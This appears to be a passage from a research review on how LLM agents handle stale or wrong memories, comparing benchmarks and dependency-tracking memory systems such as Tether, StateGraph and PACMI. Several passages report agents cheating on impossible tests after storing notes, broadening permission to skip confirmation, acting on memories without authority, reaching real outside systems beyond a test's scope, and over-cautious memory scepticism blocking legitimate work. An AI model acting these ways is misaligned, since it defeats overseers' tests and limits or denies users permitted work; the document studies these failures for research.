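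In a separate test where the stale note was one day newer than the current item, marking the current item as authoritative reduced reliance on the note by 42 points at 4B and 33 at 8B, but by 6 points or less in the smaller models. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made things worse. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a written rule on two 27B Qwen models. When they added a principle for weighing evidence to a structured list of the facts, the models' choices depended more on each source's track record, by 39 and 47 points. The principle had almost no effect on this dependence in a 9B model. Small models may therefore need a change in the data, while larger ones can also benefit from instructions.

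The study has several limits. The models are far smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026, and they differ in more than size because their developers trained each one separately. The "tool" is a line of text in the prompt, so the models could not query it again or look for a third source. Hu and Ramachandran found that letting a model reason at length didn't reduce its reliance on the note, but they tested this only in the Benefit suite, where reasoning could not reveal that the note was out of date.

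The problem extends beyond agent memory. The 0.6B model followed a wrong item in 62% of cases when the researchers presented it as a document, and in 31% when they called the same item a memory. The 8B model seldom followed it under either label.

### Larger models are not consistently safer

Studies of conflicting evidence disagree about whether stronger models are safer. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests cases in which evidence in a past conversation conflicts with a user's remembered belief or preference. For example, a model should not rank a user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. With the full conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 59.7% of these cases correctly and Qwen3-8B only 0.7%. Yet Qwen3-8B never followed a plain stale note in Hu and Ramachandran's test. The long conversation and the user's own preference probably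 explain much of the difference, so a model's score in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

The stronger model was also better at choosing the current version of a preference that had changed, at 77.7% against 27.8%. Qwen3-8B could do worse with both versions available than with only the new one. With the memory system Mem0, Qwen3-8B was right in 53.1% of cases when Mem0 retrieved only the updated preference, but in 26.4% when Mem0 retrieved both.

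Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, found the opposite pattern in live web tasks. At every step, they showed agents a memory containing plausible but wrong advice. Five models followed the advice at the first step at similar rates, between 63% and 72%. On the tasks where they followed it, the weakest model's success rate fell by 2.1 points, from 23.4%, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell by 25.5 points, from 49.0%. Similar reliance again led to different net harm, because the stronger models had higher success rates to begin with. Chen and colleagues had chosen the 77 tasks because a memory changed the outcome for Qwen3.5-27B or another Qwen model, which may partly explain the size of Qwen3.5-27B's loss.

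Results for frontier models vary too. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models repair outdated software tests. The program was correct and the agents could not edit it, so updating the test was the right repair. Agents often recorded updating the test as a general procedure for later sessions. The researchers then gave them tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of these tasks with its notes and 29% without them. The notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

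Those notes were wrong for the new tasks but still right for the original repairs, so they had not gone stale. Engineers made a similar mistake when they carried Ariane 4 assumptions over to Ariane 5. Often the problem begins when the agent writes the note. In another experiment, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor clean-up work. A grader rated 93% of the 599 notes that the agents wrote as broader than the instruction. Careful wording does not fully solve the problem, because agents also applied raw transcripts of the same work too widely.

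### When the source of a statement matters

An official-sounding source had a small effect in Hu and Ramachandran's test, and it hardly changed with model size. Carletti and colleagues likewise found that models followed dates more consistently than explicit warnings that a source was unreliable. However, in *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found clear preferences among sources in 13 open-weight models. When two sources gave different facts about an invented person, place or organisation, 11 of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

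In Schuster and colleagues' test, the conflicting facts were equally plausible and their dates did not distinguish them, so models had little besides the source to base a choice on. They also showed that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference for the more credible one. A model might therefore trust an outdated price that several notes have copied from one another over a single current price list.

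Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows how much models differ. Two sources disagree, and one has a better record: seven of its eight earlier reports proved correct, compared with four of eight for the other. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved. They made a similar comparison by changing which report described the later event. Finally, they added a trusted record that settled the question:

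| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of changing event times | Correct with a trusted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 99.8 points | 100.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 87.0 points | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 58.0 points | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 25.3 points | 96.8% |
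| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 68.2 points | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 44.2 points | 100.0% |

All six models could say which source was better, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use this when choosing. When a trusted record settled the question, nearly every answer was right. These scenarios are short and artificial and state the relevant facts explicitly, so the last column is probably close to the best an agent could do with a long, messy history. The strong response to event times is reasonable here because the times are correct, but it doesn't show how GPT-6 Sol would treat a stale note with a misleading date.

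Source can also matter because it determines what an agent may do, even when the statement is true. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built pairs of histories that contain the same claim, such as that a user lives in Seattle. In one history the user says it, which permits an agent to update the user's profile. In the other, the claim comes from somewhere else, such as a third party's report, and the agent may not act on it without approval. The table gives averages for seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

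| What the model receives | Took the forbidden action | Took the permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim alone, with an explicit authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both its source and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

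Describing the source in ordinary words helped only a little, which fits Hu and Ramachandran's result. An explicit label worked much better, as their "authoritative" mark did for the two larger Qwen3 models. The studies may therefore seem to disagree about authority partly because researchers expressed it differently. But Zhan and colleagues' labels only show who has authorised what. A label recording that the lawyers approved sending pages abroad would still be accurate after the agreement ended, so an agent would also need to know whether the approval was still in force.

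Memory systems often lose this information when they condense a history into notes. Zhan and colleagues tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes implied more authority than their source had. In a full pipeline, having a model assign a label to each memory and store it with the memory reduced forbidden actions from 16.9% to 0.0%, while permitted actions stayed at about 40%.

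### Caution without discrimination

The general warning in Zhan and colleagues' test said that memories might be distorted or unreliable. It reduced forbidden and permitted actions about equally, so the models acted less often but were no better at telling the two cases apart. Xiang and colleagues found something similar when they told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. Accuracy rose by 31.6 points when memory conflicted with evidence, but fell by 13 to 21 points on tasks that needed the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, with an average loss of 26.9 points when the model had the full conversation.

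Some frontier models may already be too cautious about memory in some settings. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes a small check, limited to 50 episodes in one domain, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed scepticism about where a memory came from. Such scepticism could protect an agent from manipulation but can also block legitimate work.

### A false premise in long-running agents

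Most of these experiments use short prompts, and many of the models are small. Real incidents show what can happen when a frontier model works for hours from a wrong premise. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

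The models' premise that they had no internet access was false from the start, not stale, so they could discover the error only from what they observed. The incidents still add evidence about what a model does when it already has signs that its premise is wrong.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run, without context, to separate instances of the same model and asked whether it came from a real system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted new evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the separate instances were asked directly, while the original model did not address the question in 27% of steps. But in another 72% it described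 the output as simulated, so the lack of a direct question explains only part of the gap.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. In replays from one point in the run, adding stronger signs that the system was real made the model much more likely to write that its target might be real (88% of replays, up from about 11%), but it still went beyond the test environment about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan, and even then the model searched for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of replays.

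Trust in the instructions is only one possible explanation. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task, and suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. Hu and Ramachandran could not have observed this effect with their short prompts, because their models had no earlier actions to continue.

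The incidents don't show how often such failures occur. Anthropic found three in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts and the fourth among transcripts that scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's tests also suggest that Claude Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

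The replays suggest some precautions for agents that inherit decisions. A separate instance can examine new evidence without the history that supports the old premise. The agent should be told explicitly when a premise has failed, and reminded just before any serious action. It also needs an acceptable way to stop. In another incident, an internal research model had lost its assigned target and gone looking for it on the internet. When Anthropic replayed that moment and allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it stopped within four turns every time.

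## Agent memory that tracks what each conclusion depends on

A warning that a premise has failed helps an agent only if the agent can tell which decisions rest on that premise. Most agent memories don't record these dependencies. They store facts and conclusions as separate items and retrieve the few that resemble each request. Several systems from 2026 record or infer the dependencies. Unlike Doyle's and de Kleer's programs, they have to find most of them in conversations.

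### Why separate facts are not enough

In the signing-key case, the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, and the key onyx v4 signs that model. A build record from session 1 lists both relations, and the agent's memory stores a passing verdict for each of the three objects. The notice revoking the key arrives in session 23, and the request to publish the library arrives in session 29.

A search for "grouse v2" finds the passing verdict on the library but not the notice, which concerns only the key. Because the notice doesn't contradict the verdict, a memory that replaces old facts when new ones contradict them would leave the verdict unchanged.

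Wang and colleagues, who built a memory called Tether for such cases, define when a version v of an object passes:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ).

Here own(v) means that nothing is wrong with v itself, and u₁ to uₙ are the versions that v directly depends on. Revoking the key makes own(onyx v4) false, so pass is false for all three objects, even though own(grouse v2) is still true.

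They then make what they call the locality observation. Imagine two copies of the agent's memory that differ only in their records about onyx v4, which list the key as failed in one copy and valid in the other. If a request for grouse v2 retrieves the same records from both copies, and none of them concerns the key, the model reads the same text in both cases. It therefore makes the same decision, or chooses between decisions with the same probabilities. Publishing is wrong if the key has failed, and refusing holds back a sound library if it hasn't. To be right in both cases, the model has to check the library again, which is the work the memory was supposed to save.

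A more capable reader has the same problem, because the text it reads is the same in both cases. Something outside that text has to change the verdict or add the missing records.

In the experiments with a memory of separate facts, the agent decided on 975 objects without a check, relying on a passing verdict that had gone stale. For 657 objects, the retrieved text contained nothing about the failed object upstream, and the agent published 645. For the other 318, the text contained such a record, but the agent still published 199. Poor retrieval was therefore only part of the problem. Showing the whole memory to both the model that wrote it and the agent that read it reduced the share of failing objects published from 62% to 25%, but made the memory text eight times as long. The model was OpenAI's gpt-6-luna with reasoning switched off. Reasoning might help when the text includes the relevant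 record, but it would not help when the record is missing.

### Recording reasons while they are in view

When an agent reaches a verdict, the reasons for it are usually in front of it. When one of those reasons fails weeks later, the verdict is usually out of view. Tether therefore records the links at the time of the verdict and uses them at the time of the request:

1. After each session, a language model reads the conversation and some retrieved records, then writes the new facts and verdicts into memory. With each verdict it lists the exact versions that the verdict rests on.
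2. When a session reports a failure, the same model changes the verdict on the failed object. It doesn't have to work out what else the failure affects.
3. When a request arrives, a short program looks through the whole memory for suspect versions. A version is suspect if its own verdict is "failed" or "unsettled", or if the memory mentions a higher version of the same object.
4. The program follows the links from each passing verdict. If it reaches a suspect version, however many steps away, it withdraws the verdict.
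5. The agent sees a withdrawn verdict as "unsettled". The stored record doesn't change, and the agent never sees the links.

For the revoked key, the result is:

| Version | Stored verdict | Rests on | What the agent sees in session 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| onyx v4 (key) | Failed | (nothing) | Failed |
| aspen v3 (model) | Passed | onyx v4 | Unsettled |
| grouse v2 (library) | Passed | aspen v3 | Unsettled |

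The agent retrieves only the records relevant to its request, so it may see only the last row. That row is enough for it to check grouse v2, find that the library doesn't pass, and decide not to publish it.

Tether hides the links and leaves the stored verdicts unchanged, which worked better than two alternatives. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent the upstream records and left it to draw the conclusion, it published 2.6% of the objects that had an upstream failure, compared with 0.3% for Tether. When they wrote each withdrawal into the memory, the rate was 2.0%. The model that updates the memory then read "unsettled" in records where no session had reported a problem, and changed 53 of these verdicts back to "passed".

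Tether treats every link as necessary. If the choice of service A rested on both the agreement and the customers' consent, Tether would withdraw the choice when the agreement ended, even though the consent alone is sufficient. In the experiments, such a mistake takes one tool call to resolve, but for service A it might take a question to the lawyers. Tether also withdraws only passing verdicts, so it would leave an outdated prohibition in place, such as the note that the in-house tool can't read handwriting.

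### Testing failures far from their consequences

To test Tether, its developers wrote FALLOUT, a program that generates invented histories about software, research and manufacturing. The objects in these histories form chains, trees and other structures. A failure may revoke one version, replace it with a new one or affect a whole range of versions. The user may ask the agent to confirm a notice of the failure, or mention the notice while asking for something else. In other cases nobody reports the failure, and the agent finds it through its own check. At least five sessions separate each failure from the verdicts it undermines.

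A language model that doesn't know the purpose of the experiment writes the user's messages. An agent without memory then plays through each history once, so every memory system receives the same conversations. At certain points the user asks an agent with memory to publish three to five objects. A tool reports whether an object passes, but not why. The agent is instructed to reuse whatever its memory establishes and check only the rest.

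The main test has 60 histories and 2,903 decisions about objects. The table counts objects that fail because of something upstream:

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object, all objects |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent checks everything | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with all earlier verdicts withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
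| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems. A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects anyway. When instructed to rely on memory in a smaller test, the agent published 37% of such objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether.

Tether used 37% fewer checks than checking everything. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was equally safe but used 32% more checks than Tether, because the agent had to recheck almost every healthy object. FALLOUT even favours this method, since its failures arrive late and close together. If failures kept arriving, the agent would soon be checking nearly everything. A narrower rule withdrew verdicts only on objects that shared a stored fact with the failed one. It worked one step from the failure (1.4% published) but not further away (46% to 57%).

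Tether saves work by not rechecking healthy objects, so it saves less when a failure affects most of what the agent handles. It also rechecks some healthy objects unnecessarily. Of the passing verdicts that were still correct, it withdrew 9.6% because the memory mentioned a newer version of something upstream. That mention still counts against the verdict after a successful check, so the agent has to check again each time it relies on the same verdict.

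Writing the links increased the tokens used to update the memory by 21%, and following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. The whole memory uses fewer tokens than checking everything once a check takes more than about 5,400 tokens. If each history serves many more requests, the threshold falls to about 1,600. An agent whose checks take very few tokens should run them all.

### Links that the memory never records

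In the main test, the relation between two objects arrives in the same message as the request to verify them. Real records are often less tidy. Wang and colleagues therefore generated 20 more histories in which some relations arrived in a session of their own:

| When the relation arrives | True links recorded | Failing objects published, Tether | Failing objects published, separate facts |
|---|---|---|---|
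| With the verification | 100.0% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| One verification session before | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| Two verification sessions after | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

If the relation comes first, the writing model has to find it among the records retrieved for the later session. It recorded all 274 links when the relation had been retrieved and none of the 52 when it had not. If the verdict comes first, the model has to add a link to an old record, and it did so for only 162 of the 236 links where that record had been retrieved.

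Almost all the harm came from the missing links. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when memory held the complete chain, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent that must not make a single mistake should still verify everything when links are incomplete.

A weaker writing model causes similar problems. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in both roles, Tether still published 30% of the objects that had an upstream failure, compared with 78% for separate facts. The model had left out a link in about half of the Tether cases and had never recorded the failure in the rest.

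The histories are synthetic and every relation in them is explicit, so the developers also replayed 24 real security advisories for software written in the Go language, using real libraries and their published dependency lists. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked the agent to recheck the affected versions, the agent published 62% of the objects that depended on those versions if its memory stored separate facts, and none if it used Tether.

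The result was worse when the user mentioned the advisory in passing. The advisory gave only a range of affected versions, and the writing model usually failed to mark the individual versions in that range. With either memory, the agent published about two thirds of the affected versions. Tether still protected the objects that depended on those versions, but only because of a rule that applies when the memory already mentions a newer version. Without that rule, the agent would have published 54% of those objects.

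### Inferring what a change affects

CUPMem, the prototype that accompanies *STALE*, stores no links between memories. When a new message arrives, it infers which old memories the message might affect. It files each memory under a domain of life and a more specific slot. For each change, it collects old memories from the slot that changed, from other slots that the change could affect, and from a general search of the store. A language model then gives each one a label:

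- KEEP if it is still usable.
- STALE if it belongs to the past.
- REPLACE if the message supplies a new value.
- UNKNOWN if the old value is unsafe and nothing settles the new one.

For example, when the cyclist breaks a leg, the change is in the health slot, but CUPMem can also search the commuting slot and retire the memory of cycling to work. Later answers can use only active memories, and the system rejects a question's premise if the memory behind it is stale.

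CUPMem averaged 68.0% on STALE with GPT-4o mini, but its scores varied widely. It did well on direct questions (91% on same-attribute conflicts and 89% on propagated ones) and on outdated premises (78% and 75%), but much worse on everyday requests (32% and 43%). Labelling a memory as stale seems to have been easier than making a sensible plan from what remained, at least with such a weak model. Like other STALE scores, these don't measure how many sound memories the system retires.

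Inferring links when the news arrives works well for those that follow from common knowledge, such as the link between a broken leg and cycling. General knowledge doesn't cover links specific to one project, such as the one between onyx v4 and grouse v2, so a memory has to record them or retrieve the text that states them.

TRACE, by Xiong and colleagues, draws similar inferences, but does so when an agent returns to a team that has carried on without it. A broad scan lists later events that might have changed a premise behind one of the agent's memories. A verifier checks each pair of event and memory to determine whether the event rules out the memory's current use. The scan can include false positives because the verifier can reject them, but any pair the scan misses is never checked.

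The remaining memories must also pass checks on permission, date, relevance and source. TRACE then chooses a limited set that covers the agent's unfinished duties. If it can't cover them all, it blocks the return or resets the agent rather than silently omitting one.

With Qwen3.5-122B, TRACE scored 52.3% on STALE's propagated conflicts, compared with 30.0% for the best other method in the main comparison. Without the scan and verifier, TRACE's score fell by 25.8 points, to about half its full score. TRACE brought no consistent gain on Memora, a benchmark in which messages explicitly state replacements.

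Xiong and colleagues also compared TRACE with CUPMem on 60 of the STALE cases:

| Method | Overall score | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Three cheaper methods | 30.0% to 33.3% | About 217,000 |
| TRACE | 58.9% | About 500,000 |
| CUPMem | 80.6% | About 1,995,000 |

CUPMem was more accurate but used four times as many tokens. TRACE's score also fell as the absence grew longer, from 73.3% for early cases to 43.3% for late ones, while its token use doubled.

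Xiong and colleagues also adapted a benchmark of group discussions so that the agent's old knowledge was still valid in half the cases and stale in the other half. With Qwen, starting from an empty memory gave 96.4% correct answers, slightly more than TRACE's 94.3%. But TRACE kept 96.0% of the valid information and rejected 98.8% of the invalid information, while an empty memory keeps none of the valid information. Accuracy alone can therefore mislead, because an agent that always forgets can answer questions well when the current facts are available but would have to redo all its earlier work.

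### Separating support from mere relatedness

Many statements in a conversation are related without depending on each other. StateGraph, by Wang and colleagues, tests each candidate link between two statements by checking whether the second would still hold if the first were no longer true and all other evidence stayed the same.

In one of their cases, a parcel's address is recorded as 12 Elm Street. Someone has printed a label from that address, estimated delivery for Thursday from the label's route, and queued an email announcing the arrival. The record also includes a gift note. When the customer corrects the address to 88 Oak Avenue, the change invalidates the label, the estimate based on the label, and the email based on the estimate. The gift note remains valid because it doesn't depend on the address, even though it concerns the same parcel.

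The answer to the counterfactual question determines the type of link. It is strict if the second statement fails, and weak if the second statement becomes uncertain or other known evidence still supports it. If the second statement is unaffected, StateGraph discards the link. When a premise later fails, the system also searches for other support, because new evidence may have arrived since it tested the link:

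| Link | Other support | What StateGraph does |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | Withdraws the dependent statement or marks it for recalculation |
| Strict | Found | Keeps it |
| Weak | None | Marks it as uncertain |
| Weak | Found | Keeps it |

Suppose StateGraph stored a strict link from the agreement to the lawfulness of using A, and the customers consented afterwards. When the agreement ends, the search should find the consent, and the conclusion that using A is lawful should be kept. The support must be independent, so a plan derived from the old choice of A would not count.

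The developers tested StateGraph on StateChangeBench, the set of 50 cases they wrote themselves. Their main score, Impact-F1, compares the statements a system withdraws downstream with those it should withdraw:

Impact-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct withdrawals, FP wrong ones and FN missed ones. Only the 40 cases with downstream effects count towards this score. All methods used DeepSeek-v4-Flash:

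| Method | Impact-F1 | Over-invalidation | Under-invalidation | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 59.5% | 12.1% | 33.8% | 6,000 |
| CUPMem, reimplemented | 64.3% | 10.6% | 29.6% | 90,600 |
| StateGraph | 79.5% | 5.2% | 10.8% | 12,500 |
| StateGraph without the counterfactual test | 65.9% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 10,000 |
| StateGraph without the search for other support | 68.2% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 11,700 |

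Removing either safeguard roughly quadrupled the rate of wrong withdrawals. The search for other support slightly increased the number of missed withdrawals, presumably because the system sometimes accepted insufficient support. StateGraph's lead over CUPMem was 6.9 points when the effect was one step away and 26.0 points when it was three or more steps away, but only ten cases had chains that long.

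StateGraph found links less reliably than these scores suggest. It failed to propose 37.5% of the true links as candidates, and its F1 score for the links it stored was 61.7%. Its developers explain that missing a link lowers Impact-F1 only if that changes a statement's status. This would account for the difference only if most of the missed links led to statements that should have stayed in place anyway. The same language model proposes the links, tests them and judges other support, so an error at one stage may recur at the next.

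### Keeping the past available

A withdrawn memory may still be the right answer to a question about the past. The organisation needs A's old price of $0.40 to check last spring's invoices, even after the price rises. *PACMI* therefore never deletes a memory or rewrites its text. It gives each one a state:

| State | Meaning | Adjustment to rank for a question about the present |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing has undermined it | +0.12 |
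| Needs verification | Something it rests on has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced its value | −0.22 |

For a question about the past, the system instead favours superseded and historical memories.

The type of link determines how a change spreads. In the paper's example, the agent learns that Hotel X is sold out for 10 January. PACMI marks the old memory about the hotel as superseded, the claim it supports as needing verification, and the decision that used this claim as historical only. If several paths lead to the same memory, PACMI applies the state furthest from active.

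PACMI answered 297 of 300 questions correctly, compared with 271 for the best alternative, an adaptation of A-Mem. The whole difference came from questions with an outdated premise. A system that let a language model rewrite old memories in place did well on questions about the present, but answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly because it had overwritten the answers.

This is weak evidence for tracking dependencies. The researchers supplied the links by hand, and each of the 100 cases has six old memories with the same chain of two links. The test therefore doesn't measure whether PACMI could find links or how it would treat a memory with other support. Switching off the spread of changes along the links raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.057). With so few memories, the model usually saw the new evidence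 even without this step. Removing the check for outdated premises raised the number of wrong answers on the same questions from 3 to 50. That check also accounts for most of PACMI's computation. The system made 400 extra model calls over the whole test, compared with 100 for the adapted A-Mem.

Six people worked on all three of Tether, StateGraph and PACMI, so the results are less independent than three separate papers would suggest.

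### Missing links and spurious links

Missing links leave stale conclusions standing. Tether's developers measured this by deleting links at random. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links is broken with probability

1 − (1 − p)^d.

With 10% of links missing, a chain of three links is broken 27% of the time. The agent is then relying on what amounts to separate facts, and with separate facts it published about 71% of failing objects at that distance. It should therefore publish about 19% of failing objects when 10% of links are missing (0.27 × 0.71). The measured rates were close to this pattern. Across all distances, the agent published 5.8% of objects with an upstream failure when 5% of links were missing, and 21.2% when 20% were missing.

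Spurious links cause unnecessary invalidations. When the developers added spurious links equal to 20% of the real ones, the agent's checks per healthy object doubled from 0.15 to 0.30, but the number of failing objects it published did not increase. In Tether, a missing link is therefore much more dangerous than a spurious one, and a writing model that is unsure about a link should probably include it.

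This advice can be wrong for a system that recognises alternative support. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for automated research that stores "support sets", each a group of evidence that is enough to justify a claim. A claim stands while at least one of its sets is intact, as in de Kleer's labels. A false link can look like a second justification, so the system keeps an invalid claim. When false links equal to 10% of the real ones were added at random, 23.4% of the invalid statements stayed in the manuscript. In the document-service example, an agent might wrongly record a customer's general contract as a second legal basis for sending data abroad, and then keep using A after the agreement ended.

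Removing 5% of the links in this ledger let 17.2% of invalid claims through, because a claim can go unprotected when a set loses one necessary piece of evidence. Flagging everything reachable from the failure, regardless of the sets, would catch all the invalid claims, but it also flagged 30.3% of the claims that another set still justified. Kumar and colleagues generated the claims and their dependencies artificially, so the percentages depend on how they built the examples.

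An agent could try to avoid missing links by recording everything it reads before reaching a conclusion. *MemShift* (2026), which studies how to update memories that a model has derived from other data, notes that such a record only approximates what the conclusion depends on. The agent may have read a page that made no difference, or relied on something it never looked up. For service A, the log would include the price lists and the handwriting test, but perhaps not the assumption that A would stay in business.

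### Revising the dependents without damaging them

Once an agent knows what a change affects, it has to revise those items, and it can introduce new errors while doing so. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, propose a principle for deciding what it may edit. Let C be the sources that have just changed and D the items that failed an earlier check and still need repair. The agent may edit

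S = everything in C or D, plus everything that depends on them, excluding the sources themselves.

Including D keeps unfinished repairs from dropping out of sight when the next change arrives.

The test used six invented workspaces, each with four linked projects and two changes to the sources. When DeepSeek Flash could edit everything and reviewed its own work, 18.8% of the items were wrong at the end. When it could edit only the affected items, 5.6% were wrong, with about the same number of input tokens. The restriction kept the model from introducing errors into items that were already right.

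Restricting edits left errors uncorrected where a dependency was missing. A language model had recovered 414 of the 426 dependencies, and all 12 omissions were in one workspace. Two stale items there were outside the set that could be edited, so the first round of revision could not correct them. GLM-5.3-Flash made no errors when it could edit everything, but with restricted editing and a single pass it left 2.8% of the items wrong. Reports of failed checks then expanded the set of items it could edit, and it corrected the remaining errors.

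A revision can also make records consistent but wrong. Suppose an organisation has switched from service A to service B and its privacy notice correctly names B, but an old note still reads "use service A". An agent that changes the notice to match the note removes the inconsistency but leaves both records wrong. DeepSeek did something similar in one workspace when it made the packaging match a faulty product upstream.

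Lin and colleagues compared rules for accepting proposed revisions, using 130 proposals from DeepSeek:

| Rule | Proposals that introduced new errors | Proposals that improved the records |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 13 | (not reported) |
| Accept everything or nothing, depending on whether every check passes | 0 | 48 |
| Accept an item only if it and everything it depends on pass | 0 | 67 |

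Checking what an item depends on would stop the agent from changing the privacy notice until it had corrected the note. The check can also delay good revisions. GLM's 114 proposals introduced no new errors even when the researchers accepted all of them, and the check raised GLM's share of wrong items slightly, from 1.3% to 1.8%, by blocking some correct changes. The guarantee against new errors holds only if the list of dependencies is complete and a program can check the rules exactly.

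## Choosing which assumptions to re-check

An agent usually can't check every assumption behind its decision before it acts, even if it has a complete list of them. Tether used 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything, but it withdraws a verdict only when its memory already contains a sign of trouble. Without such a sign, the agent has to choose which assumptions to check.

### What a check is worth

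In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, Boutilier compares the cost of a check with the value of what it might reveal. That value is the probability that a condition has failed, multiplied by the gain from learning this now instead of when the plan breaks down:

value of a check = P(failure) × (v_early − v_late).

Here v_early is the value of the best alternative plan if the agent learns of the failure now, and v_late is the value of what it ends up with if it carries on and the plan fails. The agent should check the assumption when the result is greater than the value it would lose by checking.

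The longer an assumption goes unchecked, the more likely it is to have failed. A persistence function, an idea from Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa's 1989 work on persistence and causation, gives the probability that a fact still holds some time after it was last observed. The simplest one is the exponential curve that Merimi and colleagues use. If the fact has a half-life h, meaning an even chance of having changed after a time h, the probability that it has changed after a time t is 1 − 2^(−t/h).

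Suppose that prices have a half-life of six months and the agent last checked them three months ago. The chance that they have changed is 1 − 2^(−0.5), or about 0.29. If a check would avert a $500 loss whenever they have changed, it is worth about $146. This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The recorded prices were right three months ago, and prices change at a constant rate.
- Every change would cause the loss. If only one change in four made service A more expensive than B, the check would be worth about $37.
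- The check gives the right answer, and the agent can still avoid the whole loss.
- Nothing else would reveal the change in time, such as an announcement from the supplier.

The assumption most likely to have failed isn't always the one most worth checking. The table uses the earlier illustrative rates for the agreement and the in-house tool, again after three months, with invented amounts for the gain:

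| Assumption behind choosing A | Chance that it has failed | Gain from learning now | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costs less than B | 0.29 | $500 | $146 |
| The agreement is in force | 0.08 | $20,000 | $1,600 |
| The in-house tool can't read handwriting | 0.39 | $100 | $39 |

If each check takes $50 of someone's time, the agent should check the agreement and the prices but not the tool, although the tool is the most likely to have changed.

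A simpler policy is to re-check anything older than a fixed limit. *EGO2WORLD* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a kitchen simulation built from cooking videos, has its agent go back to look when it needs an object that it hasn't seen for a set number of steps. This works well when checking takes little effort and everything changes at a similar rate. For service A, the rule would treat an agreement with an 8% chance of failure the same as a tool with a 39% chance, and it would ignore the $20,000.

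### Why the timing of checks matters

An agent also has to decide when to check. In Boutilier's example, a driver's route passes through a junction, and the road beyond it may be blocked. The driver can check that road before setting out, on reaching the junction, or both.

Suppose, using invented figures, that driving into the blockage adds 100 minutes to the trip, turning off at the junction adds 40, and taking a different route from the start adds 30. The road has a 10% chance of being blocked when the driver sets out and a 20% chance by the time the driver reaches the junction. Each check takes 3 minutes, and a blocked road stays blocked.

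A check at the junction saves an average of 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12 minutes. A check at the start seems to save 0.1 × (100 − 30) = 7 minutes. But if the driver will check at the junction anyway, learning earlier saves only 0.1 × (40 − 30) = 1 minute, plus 0.3 minutes from sometimes not needing the second check. The total of 1.3 minutes is less than the 3 minutes the early check takes, so the driver should skip it. If the different route added only 5 minutes, the early check would save 3.8 minutes and the driver should make both checks.

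An agent using service A can check the agreement when it plans a job or just before it uploads the pages. One late check is enough if the agent can switch suppliers at the last moment, but if switching takes a week of paperwork, the agent should probably check early as well.

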